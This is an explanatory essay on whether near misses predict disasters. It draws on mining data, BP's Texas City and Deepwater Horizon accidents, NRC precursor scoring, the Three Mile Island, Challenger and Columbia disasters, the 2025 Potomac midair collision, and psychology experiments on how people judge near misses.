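
The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Yorio and Moore looked for deaths a month after minor events instead of a year after, the link disappeared, because most mines had neither in most months. Hallowell and colleagues used monthly figures, so their result is close to the monthly result for mines. They also counted injuries, and in the mines lesser injuries did not predict deaths once mine size was taken into account. Their study is therefore not evidence against the mining result for near misses.

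Large differences in danger are also easier to detect from counts of minor events than small ones. Mines range from gravel pits to deep coal workings, so their danger varies widely. Major US airlines flew similar aircraft under the same rules, so their danger probably varied much less. A count of minor events might therefore help an inspector decide which of 27,000 mines to visit, even if it doesn't help a passenger choose between two airlines.

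Even a large difference in danger can stay hidden when deaths are rare. Barnett and Wang point out that an airline averaging one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade and a 26% chance of having more than one. An airline twice as dangerous would still have a 39% chance of having no more fatal accidents than the first in any decade. A count of minor events that measured the danger of both airlines perfectly would therefore often seem to have ranked them wrongly.

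Under-reporting can also weaken a real link or even reverse it. If one airline has 100 incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 150 and reports 40%, the safer airline will have 80 reports and the more dangerous one 60. Yorio and Moore name under-reporting as a limitation of their data. It probably affects injuries more than roof falls, since a manager can classify a sprain as a first-aid case much more easily than he can conceal a roof fall. This might be another reason the lesser injuries predicted so little.

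National figures suggest that injury rates are a partial guide to deaths. According to Martin and Black, whose study of seven multinationals separated potentially fatal events from the rest, the rate of non-fatal recordable injuries in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years, while the death rate fell by 25.5%. Both rates fell, but anyone forecasting deaths from the injury rate would have expected twice the improvement. Some of the fall in recorded injuries may also reflect less reporting.

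### Texas City

The most serious mistakes happen when managers use counts of one kind of event to judge the danger of another. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a processing unit when a tall tower overfilled with flammable liquid. The liquid flowed into a drum, overfilled that too, and burst out of a stack in what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) calls a "geyser-like release". The vapour caught fire and exploded.

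Six days before the explosion, the manager in charge of the refinery told its supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The refinery had also reported its "best ever" rate of recordable injuries to a visiting BP chief executive in July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall there.

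Other figures were getting worse. Liquid or gas escaped from equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. If such releases happened independently and at a steady rate, chance could easily have added about 60, but not 208. Better reporting might explain part of the rise, but the equipment was also out of service more often, and by 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 in the country on this measure. At the end of that year it had completed only a third of the actions recommended by its own investigations of process safety incidents.

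BP recorded the releases but did not use them to manage the refinery. Its executives approved a plan that focused on personal safety, which covers slips, falls and other accidents that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, and a failure can kill many people at once. Most injuries come from personal safety hazards, so an injury rate can improve while the danger of an explosion grows.

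The workforce seems to have recognized a risk of catastrophe that the injury figures didn't reflect. A few months before the explosion, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and paid too little attention to the danger of a catastrophe.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP had a similar problem in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from the Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that the contractor Transocean operated for BP. Eleven people died. Executives were touring the rig at the time, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). They had also come to share lessons from an accident that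 had injured someone on another rig.

BP's safety summary for the Gulf in 2009 showed no deaths and hardly any injuries that kept people off work. It also listed 11 events that could have been much worse, but only one concerned process safety. It left out well kicks altogether, although kicks had occurred on several of the rigs that Transocean operated for BP. A kick is an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into the well. If the crew does not control it, it can become a blowout like the one at Macondo.

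The summary had entries for overdue inspections and for completed assessments of major accident risks, but BP reported no numbers for either. The performance contract of BP's vice president for drilling set goals for cutting costs but none for process safety.

The Chemical Safety Board lists several other plants that had good injury figures before a disaster. One is the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where an explosion killed seven workers in April 2010, a few weeks after the refinery had won a national safety award. A low injury rate therefore does not rule out a disaster, but injury rates could still be useful for predicting one. The Board investigates plants after accidents, so these cases don't show how common low injury rates are at plants that never had a disaster. The stronger reason to doubt injury rates is that the injuries they count had little to do with how these disasters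 happened.

### Counting events on the path to disaster

Many safety specialists responded by proposing process safety indicators, which measure events and conditions that could lead to the particular disaster a company fears. For a refinery explosion, these might include releases of flammable material, late inspections and unfinished repairs. For a blowout, they include the number of kicks and how quickly crews respond. The American Petroleum Institute has arranged these indicators in a pyramid, which is similar to Hale's proposal of a separate pyramid for each type of event.

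These indicators have a practical advantage over counts of disasters, since a refinery may have hundreds of releases a year but a major explosion only once in several decades. Texas City had enough releases for the count to show within two years that something had changed, but not how much more likely an explosion had become, because most releases are small and the chance that one will lead to an explosion depends on its size, what could ignite it and who is nearby.

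Measuring how people respond to an event, as well as how often it happens, partly solves this problem. If crews become slower to detect kicks because the company has cut training, the number of kicks may stay the same, but the extra danger may show up in the response times.

There is still little evidence that process safety indicators predict disasters. Texas City is a single case, chosen because the refinery exploded, and a fair test would also include refineries where releases rose by half and no disaster followed. The mining study offers some indirect support, since roof falls can lead to one kind of death and were among the few events that predicted anything. But roof falls happen in underground mines, so counting them may simply have identified which mines were underground.

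An indicator can also be useful without predicting anything if it makes managers finish work they would otherwise put off. The Texas City refinery removed the completion of process safety actions from its bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed the change to the formula. But paying people for a good figure also gives them a reason to record an unfinished action as complete or leave a release out of the records.

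### When each event looks harmless

Companies can count the events that lead to disasters only if they can recognise them. In 2001 the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that this becomes very difficult in ultra-safe systems, such as the best airlines, where accidents are extremely rare. The obvious causes of crashes have mostly gone, and the accidents that remain combine several events that each looked harmless. Reports of single events therefore lose their value for predicting accidents.

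An invented example shows why this could be true. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three faults occur on the same flight: a misheard instruction, a broken warning light and a distracted first officer. Each fault occurs on 1% of flights, independently of the others. In a million flights, the airline should expect about 30,000 faults and one crash. A flight with a broken warning light has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of also having the other two faults, so a safety officer who treats a report of the light as routine will almost always be right.

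The strongest reply is that an airline can prevent the crash without predicting it. If it fixes half of the warning lights, it halves the number of crashes, even if nobody has thought of this combination of faults. Reports of single faults can help with that, and reports that also mention what else went wrong are more useful. A flight with two of the three faults has a 1 in 100 chance of having the third, and about 300 flights with only two should occur for each crash. Those flights are near misses in a stronger sense than flights with a single fault, because only one safeguard was left.

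This reply does not fully answer Amalberti's argument, because a real airline has far more than three kinds of fault. With 1,000 kinds, there are over 166 million combinations of three, and the airline cannot fix every fault or know which combinations are deadly. Analysts can narrow the search by looking at the barriers that remain instead of the faults. Many different faults can leave an aircraft relying on the same last alarm, and an analyst can notice that without listing every combination that leads to it.

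Not all accidents in very safe systems arise from unlikely combinations of events. The collision between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington in January 2025 followed years of recorded close encounters between aircraft in the same area. Very safe systems can also keep improving. By Barnett's estimates, the risk of death on a domestic jet flight in the developed world fell from 1 in 13 million in the 1990s to 1 in 70 million between 2000 and 2006, although nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from reports.

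Faults may also be less independent than they look. Suppose a second airline has the same three faults, each again on 1% of its flights, but only when it is short of staff. If one flight in ten is short-staffed, each fault occurs on 10% of those flights. All three will coincide on one flight in 10,000 overall, so the second airline should expect 100 crashes in a million flights instead of one. Both airlines would record the same number of misheard instructions, broken lights and distracted first officers. Someone would find the difference only by reading the reports and noticing that, at the second airline, all three faults kept happening on short-staffed flights.

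## Can near misses be used to calculate the probability of a catastrophe?

A count gives every event the same weight, whether one barrier was left or five. An analyst can instead estimate, for each event, the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. This is still the chance of progression, but it is based on knowledge of how the system works rather than on a ratio of past events to past accidents. US nuclear regulators have made such estimates since 1979. Road-safety researchers use another method, which starts from how close two vehicles came to colliding.

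### Two barriers on one tank

In an invented example, a gauge sticks at a chemical depot and a tank begins to overfill. Two barriers can still prevent a spill: an alarm that alerts the operator, and a valve that shuts off the flow if the operator does nothing. Each fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, so an overfill that the alarm catches counts as one ten-thousandth of a spill.

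Now suppose the same technician calibrates both devices, and a tenth of each device's failures come from a calibration error that disables both. That error alone causes a spill in one overfill in 1,000. Adding the small chance that both fail for separate reasons brings the total to about one in 925.

| Share of each barrier's failures that disable both | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent barriers |
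|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 11 times as likely |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 50 times as likely |
| All | 1 in 100 | 100 times as likely |

If each of two barriers fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of those failures is common to both, the probability that both fail is about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) includes this "beta factor" model among the methods for shared failures in its handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025).

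*β* matters most but is hard to measure. Testing the alarm and the valve separately doesn't reveal it, because each fails one time in 100 in every row of the table. Even testing them together would take about 640 tests to have an even chance of seeing a double failure in the 10% case. Analysts therefore have to rely heavily on records from other sites and their own judgement to estimate *β*.

### How the NRC scores an event

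The NRC's method, called accident sequence precursor analysis, estimates the probability of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. US law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, described compliance as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has inspectors permanently on site and the penalties are severe. The records are therefore much more complete than the voluntary reports that pilots send to ASRS.

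Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory first check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. This removes about 85% of reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). In 2024 they started with 165 reports and kept 24, of which nine proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

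A detailed analysis uses a computer model of the plant built from event trees. Each tree begins with something going wrong and branches at every safety function, depending on whether it works. The analyst enters the actual failures into the model, leaves everything else at its usual probability of failing, allows for repairs the crew might make, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that end in core damage.

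If an event forced the reactor to shut down, the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but not needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the alarm at the invented depot was broken for a month, and the tank overfills once a year on average. The chance of a spill that month rises from about one in 120,000 to one in 1,200. Although nothing happened, a spill was about eight times as likely that month as it is during an actual overfill with two independent barriers working.

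An event normally has to score at least one in a million to count as a precursor, and at least one in 1,000 to count as a significant one. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If one emergency generator was out of order for a month, and the other was down for maintenance on five of those days, they analyze those five days separately. They look back a year at most, and they can miss overlaps because plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single unit in a system that has several.

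### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a false signal reduced the flow of water to one of the steam generators at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The water-level reading for the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, went up even though the reactor was losing water. The operators apparently trusted the reading and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed another valve behind it. There were no serious consequences.

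Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators again saw the water level rising and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours, and the core was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

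Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% of full power. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.

The NRC now lists the Davis-Besse event at one in 1,000, the lowest score that counts as significant, and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama at four in ten. The Davis-Besse score may be reasonable as the chance that this event, at 9% power, would have ended in core damage, but it is a poor guide to what the same sequence could do in a reactor at full power. Analysts have sometimes allowed for such differences. When a shut-down reactor in Florida lost outside power during a hurricane in 1979, they assumed a 75% chance that it could have happened while the reactor was running.

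A useful analysis of Davis-Besse would have had to consider the reactor at full power, and also the possibility that operators would turn down pumps that were working properly. Analysts drew up the event trees in NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* after Three Mile Island, but the trees still have no separate step for operators turning down working pumps. One step covers whether emergency water is available, and another covers whether the operator closes the backup valve. A crew that believes the reactor has too much water is likely to defeat both of these barriers, so they are not independent. The level reading was a common cause of failure, like the technician who calibrated both devices at the depot.

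A government study of reactor risk in the mid-1970s had found leaks of this size much more likely than the large ones that regulators concentrated on. The Commission noted that, by the study's figures, Americans should already have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in the 400 or so reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) their plants had run. So a rough probability was available before the accident. Operators could have learned something more practical from the Davis-Besse event, which was not to cut the emergency water just because the level was rising.

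### Adding up the scores

Adding up the scores for individual events and dividing the total by the number of reactor-years also gives an estimate of the overall accident rate. For example, ten events that each had a one in 100 chance of ending in core damage add up to a tenth of an expected accident.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Three events account for most of the total. Under the NRC's current scores, Browns Ferry counts as 0.4 of an accident, a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California counts as 0.3, and Three Mile Island counts as one because the accident actually happened. These add up to 1.7 accidents in a little over 400 reactor-years, or about four per 1,000.

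The result was controversial, and the industry's institute assembled a team to review it (NRC, 1983). According to the study's preface, the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. Giving Three Mile Island a score of one also overstates the total, because it counts the accident as a certainty. As Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, the accident was not bound to happen, since the valve could have closed.

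Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. A simple count would treat all 74 as equal, which is a good reason to prefer the scores, but an error in one or two scores can distort the total.

Real accidents offer a rough check on calculated probabilities. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The three Fukushima reactors were hit by the same tsunami, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three in total. Plant models often give rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The chance of three or more accidents by now would be about one in five at the higher rate and about one in 2,000 at the lower. The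 lower rate is therefore hard to believe as a worldwide average over the whole period.

It might still be right for some plants today. No US power reactor has had a core-damage accident since 1979, so accidents alone are little help in judging how safe American plants have become. Wheatley and colleagues estimate from the precursors that the US rate has fallen by about a factor of 100 since Three Mile Island, to below one in 10,000.

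### Measuring the distance to a crash

At a road junction there may be no list of barriers to work through, but researchers can measure how close each pair of vehicles came. A common measure is the time between one car leaving a patch of road and another car arriving there from a different direction. A gap of zero is a collision. Very short gaps are rare, but much more common than crashes, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, gives a way to extend their pattern down to zero. (AI researchers have borrowed the idea to forecast rare behaviour in language models.)

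In one version, researchers collect every gap shorter than a cut-off of *u* seconds. The chance that one of these gaps is a crash is about (1 + *ku*/*s*)^(−1/*k*). The scale, *s*, measures how far below the cut-off the gaps tend to fall, and the shape, *k*, describes how quickly gaps become rarer as they get shorter. When *k* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*u*/*s*).

Suppose that a junction has 100 gaps a week under two seconds, and that *s* is a quarter of a second. The answer depends enormously on *k*:

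| Shape, *k* | Chance that a gap under two seconds is a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 9.8 million | One in about 1,900 years |
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7 a year |
| +0.1 | 1 in 357 | 15 a year |

After a week of filming, the standard error of *k* would be about 0.1, so the researchers could not rule out any row of the table. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require about 10,000 gaps, which would take nearly two years to film, and the council might change the traffic lights in that time.

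Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tried the approach on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They estimated crash rates from the gaps alone and then compared them with the junctions' crash records. The relationship was promising, but they had filmed for hours rather than weeks, and the estimates were imprecise. The method is attractive because it needs no crashes to produce a forecast, but crash records are still the only way to test that forecast. Roads have enough crashes for this test, but it is impossible for catastrophes that have never happened.

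### Cars with cameras

In the early 2000s, researchers in Virginia fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded ordinary driving for about a year. They identified 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. Because drivers didn't have to report these events themselves, the study almost entirely avoided the problem of underreporting.

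*Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used these recordings to examine whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. It found a strong relationship between the frequencies of the two and no evidence that their causes differed. But estimates based on near-crashes tended to understate how much a factor such as inattention raises the risk of a crash.

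One likely reason is that distracted drivers react late, so more of their close calls become crashes and fewer remain near-crashes. The bias may still be worth accepting for the extra precision. A count of 69 crashes has a standard error of about 12% from chance alone, compared with about 3.5% for all 830 events together. Many of the crashes were minor bumps that were never reported to the police, so the study is much better evidence about small collisions than about deaths.

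### Sequences outside the model

The nuclear method requires a known sequence of failures, and the road method requires a measurable distance from harm. Both also require many observations made under fairly stable conditions. But conditions often change when people learn something. According to Sattison, the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–79 to 0.16 in 1980–81, as plants changed their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. A forecast for 1980–81 based on the earlier rate would have been about 14 times the later estimate.

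Missing sequences are harder to deal with, because nobody can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. Hunter and Marksberry (2004), in *Results, Trends, and Insights from the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, found that about 20% of precursors from 1994 to 2002 involved a starting event or a type of failure that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. In several of these, a single cause could make multiple components fail. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a loss of compressed air would have closed certain valves and could have wrecked all the pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators. Before engineers noticed this, the plant's study had in effect given it a probability of zero. Analysts then scored it at seven in 10,000.

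Other events never received a score. In 1990 the NRC's analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. A total of that year's scores therefore leaves out most of the potentially significant events.

Extreme value theory has the same weakness in another form. The short gaps at a junction come mostly from drivers who misjudge the distance and then brake. A driver who falls asleep doesn't brake, and may have crossed the junction a hundred times with ordinary gaps before the crash.

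## Why do organisations fail to act on near misses they have recorded?

Recording a near miss helps prevent accidents only if somebody acts on the record. The most useful warning before TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974 had stayed largely inside one airline. By contrast, the FAA itself held thousands of records of the danger before the deadliest US air accident since 2001, and its own controllers had asked it to move the helicopter route involved.

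### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the investigators' analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

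The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when a controller, who needed gaps for departures, asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead. That took it over Route 4, a helicopter route along the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they could see the jet and asked for "visual separation", which makes a pilot responsible for keeping clear by eye, and the controller agreed both times. The crew did not know that a collision was coming. The instructor on board had probably fallen into a habit, common on these routes, of answering before he had found the other aircraft.

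The helicopter and airplane collided at about 278 feet, so the helicopter was too high. But even at the right height, it would have had little room. According to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to runway 33, and closer if it strayed over the water. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, although some Army pilots assumed it had.

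### How many close encounters?

From October 2021 to December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. In the same period, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions, about 13 a day, when a helicopter and a commercial airplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 cases, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

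A nautical mile is a comfortable distance if the helicopter pilot can see the airplane, so many of the 15,214 events were probably not near misses in any useful sense. Most probably broke no rule either. Controllers normally had to keep a helicopter and an airliner 1.5 nautical miles apart or 500 feet apart vertically, but visual separation has no minimum distance. An FAA official told the investigators' hearing that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", according to CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows*.

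Other records gave very different totals, as Homendy's analysis shows.

| Record | What it counted near the airport | Period | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 18 a year |
| Radar tracks | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
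| Collision warnings in cockpits | Instructions to climb or descend, whatever the other aircraft was | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| The FAA's automated risk system | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile and 400 feet | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

(The pilots' reports also totalled 85, apparently by coincidence.) The cockpit equipment issues no instruction to climb when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground. Records of its warnings therefore could not include an encounter like the fatal one.

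The FAA could not have worked out from any of these totals when to expect a collision. If each of the 15,214 encounters had a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a collision, the airport should expect one roughly every 13 months, but there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of none in the whole period. The airport's longer history makes a rate that high implausible, but three years without a collision were much weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed.

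### Who held the records

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to nearly all of this information. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport for staff review between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* applies that term when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided. At the rate in the radar tracks, about 180 encounters between June 2022 and the crash would have met the distance criterion. Homendy explained that the reviewers had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and in an airspace that relied on visual separation, usually no one had.

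PSA Airlines studied its own pilots' reports and some of the cockpit warnings, often months late, but could not see the radar data or the automated system. The Army knew even less. It did not collect flight data from its helicopters or take part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and its pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions in the area. The pilots may not have known about many of these incidents, because when an airliner's equipment reacts to a helicopter that lacks the same equipment, only the airliner's crew gets a warning.

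The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told senators in May 2026 that "the issue was not a lack of data", but a failure to act on it (Bedford, in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident*). This describes the FAA fairly, but is less fair to the airline and the Army, which could not act on records they had never seen. One helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners.

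### The controllers who asked for a different route

In 2013, close to where the 2025 accident happened, a regional jet came within 200 feet of a military helicopter and had to abandon its landing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Tower controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years. The FAA did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled that nobody higher up told them why.

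The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart where conflicts were likely. The FAA refused because its charts used that word for places on the ground. In 2023 the controllers who handle approaches to the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but their manager told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political". FAA rules also required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce evidence that anyone had done one.

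In July 2015, ASRS also received a report of a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33, the manoeuvre that the PSA crew were flying when they died.

People near the problem therefore understood the failure mechanism about a decade before anyone published the total of 15,214 encounters. The 2013 event, a chart and some arithmetic about the glide path were enough to show the danger. The total might have distracted from the mechanism, since only about 4% of arrivals used runway 33 and most of the encounters probably involved airplanes using other runways.

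Hindsight makes all this look easier than it was. Investigators knew which route and runway to examine, while FAA staff were watching the whole country. Other airports also relied on visual separation without a collision. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that such encounters had come to look like "noise in the data". But that does not excuse the failure to act on the controllers' proposals, in which they had named the place and the remedy.

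### What the NTSB concluded

In January 2026 the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations on the collision. It gave the probable cause as the FAA's failures and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to review routes and data or act on recommendations (NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*). The NTSB also faulted the helicopter crew's lookout, the tower's handling of a heavy workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

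Recommendation A-26-37 is that the FAA create an objective definition of a "close proximity encounter" and a public database of such encounters and their locations. Recommendation A-26-38 is that the agency notify everyone involved in a near midair collision while the data still exist.

A fixed definition of a near miss would have made it harder for reviewers to dismiss all 874 flagged events. An FAA manager admitted that the perceived chance of a collision could differ "from one validator to another". A public database would also let an airline or the Army find its own encounters without waiting for the FAA. But a definition based on distance alone would treat two aircraft flying apart the same as two converging, so the database would be more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring danger.

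The FAA has replied only in part. The Air Current reported in May 2026 that the agency was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, which falls short of committing to a public database. The FAA promised an update on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027. In September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable and publicly singled out the reply on cockpit displays of nearby traffic, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*.

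The FAA has done more about the hazard itself. It closed that part of Route 4, and in March 2026 it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes at more than 150 airports. But in November 2026 a National Academies committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the information it had to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked. The committee's chairman said these weaknesses had continued since the accident (Ryan (2026), in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

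### O-rings and foam

People could take every encounter that ended safely as evidence that visual separation worked. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalisation of deviance. People gradually accept a departure from the original standard as normal because it has not yet done any harm. They then use it as the standard for judging the next departure.

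The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found an eroded ring after a flight in 1981. The shuttle had come home safely, so they worked out how much erosion a ring could survive. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut about three times as deep as the observed erosion, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the rings were not meant to erode at all and that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong."

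In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk and wrote down their reasons each time. She did not think that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When each exception has been properly approved, a file full of them can look like evidence of care.

The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rings. The discussion concentrated on flights with ring damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. The commission later added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder launch. A file of near misses leaves out the uneventful flights, which were needed here to see the link with temperature.

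NASA made a similar mistake with *Columbia*, which broke up on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for such debris strikes, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. After years of repairing minor damage, NASA treated foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers ordered a study of the cause, let the next shuttle fly before the study was due, and then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s mission.

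Normalised deviance is easier to recognise after a disaster than before one, because any complicated operation has many accepted anomalies and most never kill anyone. A better warning sign is that nobody can explain what keeps the damage small. NASA's engineers could not say why some O-rings eroded and others did not, so they had little reason to expect the next ring to behave like the last.

### "It almost happened" and "it was avoided"

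Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). With Peter Madsen, they later summarised their experiments in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors rated an imaginary manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. Each participant read that the mission succeeded, that a design flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because of the chance position of the sun, or that the flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, although all three managers had made the same decisions.

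In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on a day with a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. Such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

The near misses seem to have made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. When the researchers asked, both groups put the chance of a storm wrecking the rover at 40%. Someone who knew of three lucky escapes could reasonably have suspected a lower risk and been more willing to take it, because a rover facing a 40% risk in each storm would survive three storms only about one time in five. No real rover was at stake in the experiment, so the effect might be much smaller in an organisation with engineers,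 rules and something to lose.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested whether the kind of near miss affects later decisions about preparing a home for a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants took fewer precautions after an event that looked like a disaster that had not occurred, such as a storm that left the house untouched. This effect disappeared or reversed when the event looked like a disaster that had almost occurred, for example because a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. The person was unhurt in both cases, but the second kind of event made the harm easier to imagine.

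Airline records fit this pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. The study is observational, so other differences between the two kinds of event could explain part of the result, but the finding makes it less likely that the effect exists only in the laboratory.

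A safety office could apply this with little effort when it writes up near misses. Instead of describing a harm that the crew avoided ("The crew received a warning and climbed"), it could describe the same event as something that almost happened ("The warning was the last barrier, and it would not have worked 300 feet lower").

### Owners, thresholds and replies

At Reagan National, the controllers in the working group already believed that a collision had almost happened, but they had no authority to move the route, so better wording would not have been enough.

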